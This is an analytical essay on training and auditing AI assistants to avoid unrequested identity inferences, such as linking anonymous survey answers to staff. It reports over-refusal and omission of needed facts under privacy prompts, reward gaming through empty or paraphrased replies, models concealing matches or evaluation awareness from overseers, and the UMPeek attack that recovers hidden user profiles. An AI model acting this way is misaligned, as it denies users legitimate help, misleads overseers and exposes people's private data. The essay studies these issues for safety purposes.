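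A user-level default suits the norm better than a guideline does. If an analyst uploads two files with the same columns, the assistant could take that context as a sign that the analyst wants them joined, and a guideline might then be overridden in the case that prompted the norm. Operators can also add some protection. Under the new Spec, according to KIberblick, preferences that the model infers from context may never override explicit instructions at the same level or above. If the company that supplies the HR software instructs the assistant to keep individuals out of survey analysis, the assistant can't set that aside because the analyst seems curious.

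But an employer who controls the software could instruct the assistant to identify the author of every critical answer. The standing norm would then no longer apply, because the employer would have requested the inference. Any protection would have to come from a rule about requests that no operator can change, like the root privacy rule of 2025. Mowshowitz reports that when OpenAI explains what root rules are for, it now puts more emphasis on exposing private personal information and less on physical harm, a change he dislikes. Employees have more reason to welcome it, because without such a rule, one line in the software's setup could remove the anonymity their employer had promised them, and they would have no way of finding out.

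## Can it be trained without making assistants less useful?

A developer who has chosen a wording can apply it most simply through the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. Training takes more work, but it can change what a model does when no instruction mentions privacy. Nobody appears to have trained a model on the standing norm itself, so the closest measurement of its effect on usefulness comes from a privacy prompt that Ko and colleagues added to InferLink.

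### A prompt that banned all matching

The agents worked on the same tables and requests with and without the prompt. The table shows how often they identified the person who appeared in both files, and their average score for completing the task, where 1 is full success.

| Request | Measure | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary analysis | Identified the person | 40% → 5% | 13% → 0% | 77% → 7% |
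| | Task score | 0.82 → 0.75 | 0.87 → 0.77 | 0.97 → 0.92 |
| Find anyone in both tables | Identified the person | 48% → 7% | 85% → 0% | 92% → 7% |
| | Task score | 0.73 → 0.63 | 0.85 → 0.79 | 0.98 → 0.82 |
| Find a named person | Identified the person | 72% → 20% | 85% → 2% | 98% → 3% |
| | Task score | 0.77 → 0.60 | 0.87 → 0.82 | 0.99 → 0.45 |

During ordinary analysis, the prompt stopped 42 of Claude 4.5's 46 identifications, and Claude's score fell by the equivalent of three tasks out of 60. o4-mini made 21 fewer identifications, and its score fell by the equivalent of about four tasks. GPT-5 had identified only eight people without the prompt, but its score fell by the equivalent of six tasks. With 60 cases, some of that drop may be due to chance.

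When the user named a person to find, Claude's score fell by more than half. Some loss was to be expected because the prompt included an instruction to refuse such requests. But GPT-5 identified almost nobody under the same prompt and still scored 0.82, so most of the score can't have depended on finding the person. Ko and colleagues conclude that Claude over-refused, declining legitimate comparisons of the two files as well as the search.

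The prompt banned all matching, so it was much broader than the standing norm and would also have stopped an insurer's fraud investigator from matching records. The agents also knew from the prompt to expect one file of real identities and one of anonymous data, while an ordinary assistant has to work out for itself what kind of data it has.

A norm limited to unrequested inferences would not apply to the last two requests, because the user asks for the match. The drop in score should be closer to the 5 to 10 points that the agents lost in ordinary analysis, and perhaps smaller, because the model could still match records when a task required it. The norm might also prevent fewer unrequested identifications, because InferLink's ordinary tasks draw on both files and an agent allowed to match records when necessary will sometimes wrongly decide that a match is needed. Running the benchmark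 again with the narrower wording would show how large each effect is.

### Why cautious instructions overshoot

Merely mentioning privacy can make a model withhold information it should share. In *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts*, Yi, Suciu and colleagues (2025) gave three models 986 short scenarios and asked whether sharing the information in each was okay. Sharing was appropriate in half of them. They then repeated the question with a request to consider privacy norms.

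| Model | Appropriate sharing it approved | Approvals that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.0% → 40.6% | 86.5% → 91.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.7% → 61.5% | 85.6% → 93.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.7% → 43.8% | 92.2% → 95.6% |

For Gemini, these percentages mean the extra sentence prevented about 34 wrong disclosures and blocked about 140 right ones. On a second set of scenarios, the rate at which Claude approved appropriate sharing fell from 75.2% to 33.0%, while the share of its approvals that were correct rose only from 99% to 100%. Even an instruction to share as much as possible while respecting privacy reduced appropriate sharing in four of six comparisons.

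Yi and colleagues trace many of the errors to missing context. In one scenario, an insurance agent sends clients' insurance information to a coworker in a direct message. The dataset labels this inappropriate, but Gemini approved it, assuming that the company had proper security and that such messages were normal there. When the researchers supplied the missing details, the models improved by up to 13.3% in precision (the table's right-hand column) and up to 22.3% in recall (the middle column). These were 2025 models limited to one-word answers, but an assistant given a survey and a staff list lacks the same kind of context. It may not know, for instance, whether the employees agreed to let the company link their answers to their names.

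More structured instructions may protect privacy with less loss of usefulness. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* describes PrivacyChecker, a prompt that makes the model list each flow of information by the five parameters of contextual integrity and decide whether to allow that flow, all before writing anything. On PrivacyLens, a test of what agents disclose in messages and posts, PrivacyChecker cut GPT-4o's leaks from 33.1% to 8.3%, and Microsoft reports that the model could still complete its tasks.

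Newer models also seem better at following a privacy instruction without withholding more of what the task needs. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 200 invented tasks, such as emailing a logistics officer a list of households that need emergency rations. In that task, Claude Opus 4.7 added medical notes on malnourished children, although the officer needed only names, family sizes and registration numbers. The table shows how often messages leaked something sensitive or omitted something the task needed, with and without a privacy instruction.

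| Model | Leaked | Omitted | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.3% → 14.5% | 18.3% → 17.5% | 63.2% → 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.1% → 22.8% | 10.8% → 16.5% | 57.9% → 64.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.9% → 21.1% | 17.3% → 19.0% | 56.9% → 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.4% → 30.3% | 36.1% → 32.6% | 37.3% → 47.9% |

Both Claude models omitted more needed facts after the instruction, while GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro omitted slightly fewer. Omitting a needed fact is milder than refusing, but it is still a form of over-refusal because the user gets a worse result on a legitimate task. The omission figures are the less reliable ones, because human annotators agreed about omissions only slightly more than chance would predict. This was partly because they saw the messages but not the files behind them.

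### Learning from examples, rewards and reasons

Research on training for contextual integrity has so far dealt with whether a model shares facts it already has. The same methods would apply to a norm about inferences.

In supervised training, developers collect requests with good replies and adjust the model to make it more likely to produce those replies, word by word. An example for the standing norm would pair the HR analyst's two files with a turnover report that names nobody. Good replies are expensive to write. The model is also trained only on text it didn't write, so it may not recover well once its own reply starts to differ from the examples.

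In reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to the same request, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Lan and colleagues scored each reply by the share of needed facts it included minus the share of forbidden facts. A reply with three of four needed facts and one of two forbidden ones scores 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25, and removing the forbidden fact raises the score to 0.75.

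According to Microsoft, this training cut leaks on PrivacyLens by 17 to 19 percentage points for three of four small models, with little change in helpfulness. The fourth, a Llama model, started with far fewer leaks and did not improve. Microsoft presents the training as a fix for a reasoning prompt that made replies too conservative. That description fits Mistral, since the prompt alone cut its helpfulness from 1.78 to 1.17 out of 3 and training brought it back to 1.84. But two of the other models became more helpful with the prompt alone.

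The third method teaches the model reasons. *It Takes Two* (2026) proposes a version in which the model first explains why the task calls for including or leaving out each fact in an example. A copy of the model that can see these explanations then acts as a teacher. The student model writes its own reply without seeing them, and training moves its probability for each next word toward the teacher's.

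The student learns from two such teachers, one given the reasons for including facts and the other the reasons for withholding them, and is trained toward responses that both make likely. Suppose the first teacher gives a 50% chance to reporting turnover, 40% to naming the supervisor and 10% to refusing, while the second gives 50%, 5% and 45%. To get the combined target, each pair of chances is multiplied, the square root is taken, and the results are rescaled to add up to 100%. The target is then 59% for reporting turnover, 17% for naming the supervisor and 25% for refusing, so the option that is most likely under both teachers gains at the expense of the others.

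*It Takes Two* compares the three methods on the same invented examples. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model.

| Training | Withheld private facts | Included needed facts | Did both | Leaks on PrivacyLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9% | 75.3% | 26.0% | 41.0% |
| Supervised | 70.7% | 59.2% | 43.3% | 40.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 41.1% | 67.7% | 26.9% | 37.9% |
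| Reasons | 82.2% | 69.3% | 57.3% | 32.5% |

Every method made this model leave out more of what the task needed, though training on reasons had the smallest effect. Reinforcement learning did unusually badly on this model. On a Llama model, it raised the share of replies that did both from 34.8% to 64.4%, close to the 66.3% reached by training on reasons.

The explanations mainly improved usefulness. When the teachers saw only lists of allowed and forbidden facts, Qwen3-4B still withheld private facts 79.7% of the time, but included the needed ones only 54.8% of the time, down from 69.3%. A model may learn from a bare list what to avoid, but not where the prohibition ends. For the standing norm, the explanation would be that the turnover report doesn't depend on who wrote which answer, and the model could also use this to judge when a match would be acceptable.

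### Rewards that a model can satisfy the wrong way

Lan and colleagues' scoring rule checks for exact strings of text, so it misses paraphrases, as Tamber and colleagues point out. If the forbidden string is the supervisor's name, a model could write "the longest-serving supervisor on the night shift" without penalty. In 37 of the 729 examples in the data, the same text, such as "250 attendees" in a hotel booking, counts as both allowed and forbidden.

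Tamber and colleagues based the training reward on human judgment instead of string matching. They collected 3,516 annotations from 599 people, who marked what each of two example replies leaked or omitted and explained why. During training, a model used those notes to compare new replies to the same request. On a small Nemotron model, string matching cut leaks from 56.1% to 38.3% but raised omissions from 53.4% to 61.5%. The reward based on people's notes cut leaks to 28.6% and slightly reduced omissions, to 51.2%.

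Even so, the researchers had to penalize short replies to keep the model from avoiding leaks by writing almost nothing. A reply lost up to four points if its word count was less than half the average of the two examples.

Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *PrivAct*, show how much depends on what a useless but discreet reply earns. They trained models on pairs of better and worse replies, using a reward that credits helpfulness only when nothing leaks:

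R = b + (1 − b)·H² if nothing leaks, and R < 0 if any private fact leaks,

where H is helpfulness from 0 to 1 and b is the reward for leaking nothing.

 Any leak makes the reward negative, however helpful the reply is. Replies that scored at least 0.5 became the "better" examples.

Helpfulness was rated on four levels, scored as 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. If b is 0, a discreet reply reaches 0.5 only with the top helpfulness rating. If b is 0.45, a discreet reply rated ⅓ reaches about 0.51, so it qualifies. If b is 0.5, a discreet reply qualifies even if it is completely useless.

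| Llama-3.1-8B | Leaks | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9.7% | 0.71 |
| b = 0 | 12.1% | 0.82 |
| b = 0.45 | 6.3% | 0.74 |
| b = 0.5 | 4.5% | 0.64 |

Helpfulness fell below the untrained model's only in the last row, probably because empty replies had started to count as good. A developer training the standing norm could make the same mistake by rewarding every reply that names nobody.

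### Matched triples

The norm depends on the request, so the training data should keep the files the same and change only the request, as InferLink does. Suppose a pharmacy has two patient lists after a merger, one with names and one with only codes. Both lists give birth months, districts and collection times, and one woman is on both.

| Linkage is | Request | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| Not needed | Count the prescriptions in each file by month | Give the counts and identify nobody |
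| Needed | Combine each patient's prescriptions so that the pharmacist can check for dangerous combinations | Match the records and flag doubtful matches |
| Requested for harm | Find out which code belongs to the user's former girlfriend | Decline to identify her |

If a model learns never to join two files, it will fail the second request. Learning to join them whenever it can would make it fail the first and third. The third request falls outside the standing norm, but without it in training, the model might learn to identify someone whenever a user asks.

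The files should vary so that the model can't rely on shortcuts. Some pairs should have nobody in common, and some anonymous files should not be labeled as anonymous. Subjects should vary too, because a model trained mostly on pharmacies might learn to be careful about medicines and still name the supervisor. The three models that wrote scenarios for Tamber and colleagues all tended to write about medicine, so the researchers capped any one domain at 25%.

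A reward for these triples could be

R = T − a·N − b·W,

where T is task success from 0 to 1, N is 1 if the model identifies someone needlessly or for a harmful purpose, and W is 1 if it withholds help that the user should have had. For the harmful request, success means declining. The table uses a = 1.5 and b = 1.

| What the model does | Not needed | Needed | Harmful | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
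| Always matches and names | −0.5 | 1 | −1.5 | −0.33 |
| Never matches | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Refuses everything | −1 | −1 | 1 | −0.33 |
| Matches only when needed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Without the penalty for withheld help, a model that never matched would average 0.67 and one that refused everything would average 0.33. The equal split also matters because if only one request in 20 needed a match, a model that never matched would average 0.9 even with the penalty, so training would do little to teach it which requests need one.

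The penalties also determine how sure the model must be before it matches anyone. Let q be the probability that an ordinary task needs the match. Matching earns q + (1 − q)(1 − a) on average, and not matching earns (1 − q) − bq, so matching is better when

q > a / (1 + a + b).

With a = 1.5 and b = 1, the threshold is 43%. If a developer worried about bad publicity raised a to 8 and removed b, the threshold would be 89%. The choice of penalties alone would then cause over-refusal, because the model would withhold a match with an estimated 85% chance of being necessary.

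The model could also ask the user what the task requires. If asking first earns 0.5, it is the best choice when q is between 25% and 67%. Yi and colleagues' results suggest that users' answers would help, though a model that asked about every pair of files would soon annoy people.

### Teaching silence instead of abstention

A reward based only on the final reply gives full marks both to a model that never matched the supervisor and to one that matched him, opened his old appraisals to check, and then left him out of the report. If comparing individuals makes the turnover analysis even slightly better, the second model scores higher, and training favors it. Training on requests that do need a match also rewards skill at matching. The easiest way for a model to score well across all the requests may therefore be to keep matching everyone and leave the unrequested matches out of its replies.

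Staying silent about a match is only partly a failure, because the proposed wording lets the assistant notice one, but the reward also has to cover confirming, storing and acting on it. During training, a developer can record every search, file and memory entry, and set N = 1 if any of them contains a needless match. *It Takes Two* acknowledges that it evaluated only final replies, not reasoning, tool calls or memory updates, so some of its gains could come from assistants that still made matches but didn't mention them.

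Penalizing matches in the model's written reasoning is riskier, because the model might learn to use them without writing them down. *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* (2026) instead trains models to follow instructions about how they reason, such as reasoning in the voice of Albert Einstein, using examples with no privacy content. The idea is that a model that follows these instructions will also follow privacy instructions when it reasons.

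Actions based on an unstated match are harder to penalize, but the definition of ideal behavior in *It Takes Two* suggests a way:

P(reply | needed facts, private facts, task) = P(reply | needed facts, task).

In words, adding private facts that the task doesn't call for should not change how likely any reply is. A developer could ask for a list of candidates for promotion twice, once with the original survey and once with the job and district on the bitter answer changed to fit someone else. If the supervisor's chances of being listed differ, the match has influenced the list, whatever the model says. But when *It Takes Two* trained a model directly on a version of this condition, the model increasingly withheld facts that it needed. A penalty of this kind would have to be combined with a reward for doing the task well.

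### Will the training carry over?

Models often improve much more on the kind of case they trained on than on others. Using the reward based on human notes, Tamber and colleagues cut Qwen3-8B's leaks by 33 percentage points on their own test but by only 2 on PrivacyLens. For Nemotron, the drops were 28 and 11 points. The comparison is rough because the tests measure leaks differently and PrivacyLens sometimes labels facts the recipient asked for as secrets. Helpfulness on PrivacyLens rose for both models, but on the researchers' own test, the share of Qwen3-8B's replies that left out needed facts rose from 41.2% to 48.8%.

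The result closest to aggregation comes from Cheng and colleagues, who used their trained models as defenders in Patil and colleagues' test. In that test, someone tries to piece together a secret from several agents' harmless answers. The share of scenarios in which the agents blocked the secret but still allowed the harmless conclusion rose from 42.4% to at most 46.3%. Training a model not to reveal a given fact apparently teaches it little about what can be inferred from several facts together, so examples about disclosure are unlikely to be enough to teach the standing norm.

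Training on reasons has transferred better in some tests. In CIMemories, which tests what models leak from memory, a Qwen model trained this way had leaked fewer than 5% of the facts it should have withheld after 48 tasks. The untrained model had leaked about 26%, and the model trained with reinforcement learning had leaked 21%.

Broader alignment research supports teaching reasons, with limits. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on cases like those in the test also improved test scores, but not results on separate audits. Jack Lindsey, also of Anthropic, wrote in the December 2026 *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape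 Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

Lindsey's assessment is the safer assumption for a norm that nobody has yet trained. Kutasov and colleagues' audits also suggest that a model trained on matched triples could do well on new triples and still name the supervisor in an ordinary conversation. A developer could therefore combine the triples with explanations of the norm and reserve whole fields, such as schools or housing, for testing. Those tests should include requests that require a match, since a model can also overapply a lesson and refuse to remove duplicates from a mailing list.

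## Can anyone check that an assistant complies?

A developer could learn something about an assistant before release from good scores on reserved test cases. The HR analyst's company, a regulator or the warehouse supervisor might also want to know whether it follows the norm in daily work. What they can learn depends on which records they can see. The analyst has the assistant's replies and perhaps its saved memories. Her company may have logs of the files it opened and the searches it ran. With most commercial models, only the developer can see its full written reasoning and internal activity. The supervisor has none of these.

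### Five places to look

A reply can show that the assistant stated an inference. If the turnover report says the supervisor wrote the bitter answer, any reader can see the breach, and a careful reader will also notice a description that fits only him. But a report that never mentions him is weak evidence about what the assistant did beforehand. The assistant may have matched the answer to him, read his appraisals and left all of this out of the report. Training with a reward based only on replies can teach a model to do this.

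Tool calls are the best evidence that an agent looked for confirmation. It might open the supervisor's old appraisals, or search the web for his name together with a phrase from the survey answer. The software around the model logs these actions, so an auditor doesn't have to trust the model's account of them. The web search would also disclose both the name and the phrase to the search company. Other log entries are ambiguous, because appraisals may help explain why people leave, and code that joins two tables by job and district may have a legitimate purpose. If the tables are short, the model can find the match by reading them, and no tool call will record the match.

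Stored memories are easy to check if they are in plain language, since an auditor can search them for the supervisor's name or for a column that pairs answers with employees. But an entry may not show whether the user stated something or the assistant inferred it. Some systems instead compress a person's history into lists of numbers that a human can't read.

Written reasoning, the text in which many models work through a task before answering, can show a match as the model makes it. If no match appears there, that is much weaker evidence that the model didn't make one. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the visible reasoning of frontier models is becoming less informative. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also cites a finding that frontier models change their behavior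 according to who they infer the user is, but rarely mention it.

That leaves internal activity, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. This is the only place an auditor could hope to find a match that the model never wrote down or used.

### The same task with and without a match

An auditor who can run the assistant can test for breaches instead of waiting for one to turn up in the records. In a paired test, the auditor gives the assistant the same task twice, once with an identifiable person in the data and once without. For the turnover survey, the first run would use the original files. For the second, the auditor would change only the job and district on the bitter answer, to a combination that no employee has. The analyst's question doesn't depend on who wrote the answer, so the assistant should behave in much the same way both times.

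*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes a similar check for sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. A program generates 20 tasks and runs each with and without a cue that the model is being evaluated. A second model rates the replies from 0 to 10, and the program reports whether the average rating is more than 1.5 points lower with the cue. Steinhardt also wants oversight systems to find out whether a model treats users differently once it infers something about their identity.

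The auditor should compare replies, searches and memory entries separately, because a difference may appear in only one of them. Models also vary from run to run, so one pair is weak evidence. Suppose the auditor runs 200 pairs, and the assistant opens the supervisor's appraisals only in the original version in 12 pairs and only in the altered version in 2. If the match made no difference, each of these 14 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and 12 or more would favor the original about 0.6% of the time.

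The paired test can also show whether the assistant's warnings about shared columns depend on a match. If the warnings are much more common with the original files, they do depend on one.

The auditor has to count breaches in each version as well as compare the two. An assistant that always names the nearest fit would name the supervisor in the first version and an innocent colleague in the second, so a count of names would show no difference. The test also can't detect a match that doesn't affect what the assistant does.

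A model may also behave better because it recognizes a test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. A staff list full of invented people might reveal the test. Real staff lists would be more convincing but would expose real employees to the breach the auditor is looking for.

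### How much a clean record proves

Suppose an auditor runs n independent tests and finds no breach. If the true breach rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 runs without a single breach. By the same rule, GPT-5's perfect record on ordinary analysis under Ko and colleagues' privacy prompt, which covered 60 cases, is compatible with a true rate of nearly 5%.

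One breach in 3,000 runs would raise the upper bound on the breach rate to about 0.16%. To bring it back to 0.1%, the auditor would need roughly 4,750 runs in total, with no further breach. An assistant with a breach rate of 0.1% would still breach the norm about 1,000 times in a million similar tasks.

The runs must also be independent. If the auditor has only 30 pairs of files and runs each 100 times, that makes 3,000 runs, but the assistant may behave almost identically every time it sees the same files. In the worst case, the auditor has effectively tested only 30 situations and can rule out only rates above about 10%. Writing varied cases is therefore likely to be harder than running them.

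Monitoring real conversations has a different difficulty, which is that nearly all of them are innocent. Suppose that 1 task in 1,000 contains a breach, and that an automatic detector catches 95% of breaches but wrongly flags 2% of innocent tasks. In 100,000 tasks, it would produce these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No breach | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |

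Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms are right, or about 4.5%. For half the alarms to be right, the detector would have to flag fewer than one innocent task in 1,000. If a second detector were equally accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, about 69% of the alarms raised by both would be right. But their mistakes would probably overlap, since a report that properly names an employee for some other reason could mislead both.

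The auditor can't easily correct the estimate by subtracting the expected false alarms, either, because the breaches raise the share of flagged tasks only from 2% to 2.09%. If the true false-alarm rate were 2.1% instead of 2%, the error would be as large as that increase. Such a detector can help to choose conversations for review, but an alarm is far from proof that an assistant broke the norm.

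### Recovering a hidden profile from ordinary choices

An assistant's choices may reveal what it has stored about a user, even when nobody can read the stored information directly. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used this principle to build an attack called UMPeek, described in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*. By "user model" they mean whatever information about a user a system draws on when it makes a decision. The attacker is someone the assistant is supposed to deal with, such as a service provider, who can make only ordinary requests and may not ask about the user's profile.

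UMPeek counts a recommendation as evidence only if the request left the choice open. For example, if someone asks for a restaurant without mentioning diet and the assistant recommends vegetarian places, one possible explanation is that the user is vegetarian. UMPeek first repeats the request to see whether the choice recurs. It then switches to another task, such as arranging catering, in which the same explanation predicts a vegetarian choice. It accepts a claim based on a recommendation only if later behavior supports the claim and none contradicts it.

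The researchers tested this on four sets of personalization tasks, with a Qwen3-14B assistant connected in turn to three memory systems. They ran 48,969 combinations of task and memory system, each with up to 16 follow-up requests. They scored the recovered claims by F1, which combines the share of claims that are correct with the share of the true facts recovered. A perfect score is 1. UMPeek averaged 0.619, and the best of seven earlier attacks averaged 0.100.

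Tests on a smaller, balanced sample showed where the information came from.

| What the attacker used | F1 |
|---|---|
| Full UMPeek | 0.651 |
| Follow-up requests in a fixed order | 0.281 |
| No follow-up requests | 0.153 |
| Text of the first reply only | 0.003 |

The fixed sequence used about as many requests as the full method, so most of the gain came from choosing each request based on the earlier answers. The first reply alone revealed almost nothing in these tests, but in a separate test of the personal assistant OpenClaw, the first response contained a revealing choice for all 25 facts that the researchers had selected.

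Li and colleagues also tested UMPeek on memory services from Google, Amazon and the company Mem0. They supplied invented histories, confirmed that each service had retained 20 facts, and allowed three requests per fact. UMPeek's average F1 was 0.500, against 0.180 for the best competing method. In one case, a request for lesser-known places in Iceland returned suggestions suited to photography, and UMPeek recovered the user's interest in travel photography from them. With 20 facts per service, these figures are rough, and UMPeek's lead on Google's service could be due to chance.

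An auditor could adapt the method and would have advantages over an attacker. The auditor can plant the facts, read the assistant's memory where it is readable, and run the same assistant with an empty memory. To test the mailbox case, for example, the auditor could invent a colleague with calendar gaps, a pharmacy receipt and a changed lunch order, then ask the assistant to order a team lunch and plan a work trip. If the colleague's meal never includes raw fish and her flights are always short, the assistant may have concluded that she is pregnant.

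UMPeek alone can't establish that this was an aggregation inference, because it recovers the information a system uses, not how the system got it. The auditor could find out by removing one clue at a time. If the raw fish returns whichever of the three clues is removed, the assistant was probably combining them. If it returns only when the receipt is removed, the receipt was enough.

The method also makes too many mistakes to serve as proof. On the balanced sample, an average of only 63% of the claims it accepted matched the facts on record. Li and colleagues tested claims about the user the assistant represented, and nobody has shown that the method works equally well for colleagues who appear in the user's mailbox. UMPeek also couldn't detect a match that an assistant made and then ignored.

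After 16 follow-ups in their tests of defenses, UMPeek still recovered about 65% as much as before when the assistant used PrivacyChecker, the prompt that makes a model examine each flow of information. It recovered about 90% as much when the assistant instead reasoned about what the requester could do with a reply. Both defenses examine one reply at a time. An auditor who reads replies separately, as Huang and colleagues' second model did in *InferPriv*, could likewise miss a conclusion that becomes clear only from several replies together.

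A third defense worked better because it compared each choice with the one the assistant would have made without personal information, and withheld choices that differed too much. It lowered UMPeek's average F1 to 0.187. In a smaller test, removing the comparison raised F1 from 0.179 to 0.242, while removing the defense's record of earlier requests raised it only to 0.190. The comparison is close to the paired test, and this result suggests that auditors should look for the effects of a hidden inference by comparing choices made with and without personal information. However, no setting of the defense both stopped recovery and kept the assistant as useful as before.

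### Reading internal activity

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team is making progress in translating a model's internal activity into text. Such tools already underlie monitors that Anthropic runs on deployed models, but the team doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Lindsey says the work is urgent partly because models do a growing amount of thinking without writing it down.

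Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, also at Anthropic, trained one translator of this kind. One copy of the model turns a snapshot of internal activity into a written description, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the snapshot from the description alone. The descriptions sometimes mention a user's gender or occupation when the context implies it, which is the kind of evidence an auditor wants. But training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so a fluent sentence about a user may still be wrong. The researchers checked their main cases with other methods.

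A simpler tool is a probe, a small classifier that predicts a trait from a model's internal activity. In 2024, Chen and colleagues (not the group that built the profiling agent) trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and economic status from a Llama model's activity. The probes were right 91% to 98% of the time. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared them with a classifier that used no language model and looked only at words and fragments of words in the conversations. This classifier did about as well as the probes, scoring 0.91 to 0.98 even when it saw only the users' side. The invented users' wording evidently revealed their traits, so the probes' high accuracy could not show whether the model had inferred those traits itself.

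Holmov and colleagues tried to isolate what a model believes about its user, whether or not the belief is true. They asked three small open models multiple-choice questions about the user in each conversation, covering 13 attributes such as gender, education and trust in AI. They then compressed the model's activity on the conversation into 128 numbers, training the compression so that a second copy of the model could use them to give the same answers without seeing the conversation. Probes could read the beliefs from these numbers almost as well as from the full activity, which is 32 times larger.

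In their comparison, the older method's probes, trained on prompts in which users stated or strongly signaled their attributes, scored 0.98 to 0.99 on similar prompts but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes on the new list scored 0.66 to 0.68 on those conversations. An auditor who validated a tool on explicit statements such as "I am a nurse" could therefore greatly overestimate how well it detects conclusions the model pieced together.

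All of these tools have a deeper problem as proof that a model drew an inference. The multiple-choice question asks for the inference, so the model may draw it only when asked. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) has the same limitation. A user mentions lifting heavy weights and asks for a Wikipedia-style fact box about themselves, and the researchers look for the neurons involved when the model fills in the user's gender. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) points out more generally that a successful probe shows only that information is available, not how much it shapes the model's internal representation. The supervisor's identity, for example, is available from the two files whether or not the assistant has worked it out.

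An auditor could change an assistant's belief about its user to test whether the belief influences what the assistant does. This gives better evidence than only reading the belief. When Holmov and colleagues shifted a Llama model's internal representation of a user attribute, such as from male to female, 78% of its answers about that attribute changed, compared with 13% after a random shift of the same size. The intervention was imprecise, because it also changed 37% of answers about other attributes. Changing the user's apparent intent also changed whether the models refused the same harmful request.

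However, these experiments concern traits of the user. Checking the turnover case would require a tool that detects whether the model has matched one row of a survey to one row of a staff list, and none of this research tests for that.

### Audits that create profiles

Checking whether an assistant makes forbidden inferences can itself produce those inferences. If a company asks its assistant to log every inference it avoided, the log might contain the entry "did not tell the analyst that the night-shift supervisor wrote answer 14". Anyone who read the log would learn who wrote the answer, and a year of such entries about one employee would be a profile. A tool that translates the assistant's internal activity into text creates a similar risk, because it can turn a passing guess about someone's health into a sentence that the company might store.

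Research on such tools also requires data. Holmov and colleagues took about 27,000 of their conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with an AI assistant. They asked the models about 13 attributes for each conversation, which produced roughly 350,000 guesses about the people who had written them. With live monitoring, people also read the conversations. In the example with 100,000 tasks, reviewers would have to open 1,998 innocent conversations to find 95 breaches, and some of those conversations would contain things the users would not want a reviewer to see.

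Paired tests avoid most of this if the people in them are invented. Li and colleagues used invented histories and their own accounts to test commercial services, and they acknowledge that others could use the same method to learn about real users. When an auditor needs records of real use, the tool logs and memories a system already keeps are a better starting point than a new list of suspected inferences. The auditor can delete the names and report how many needless matches turned up in each kind of task. Even a count can reveal something about people in a small team, so companies should apply the same minimum group size to audit results as they do to surveys.

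### Which acts an auditor can check today

An auditor with a company's logs can check three acts today, though not perfectly. Statements about who someone is appear in replies, searches for confirmation usually leave tool calls, and stored conclusions appear in files and memories if the system keeps them as readable text. An assistant might also act on a match without mentioning it, for example by leaving the supervisor off a list of candidates. One such case will rarely prove anything, but a paired test can reveal the pattern over many runs.

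Nobody can yet reliably check whether an assistant formed the inference, so a norm against forming it would rest on trust in the developer. The wording proposed earlier doesn't depend on that trust, because it lets the assistant notice a match and regulates what the assistant does next. But checking that still requires access the supervisor lacks, and his employer, who has it, may be happy to know who wrote the answer. A regulator or an outside auditor would need the power to demand the logs or run the tests on the supervisor's behalf.
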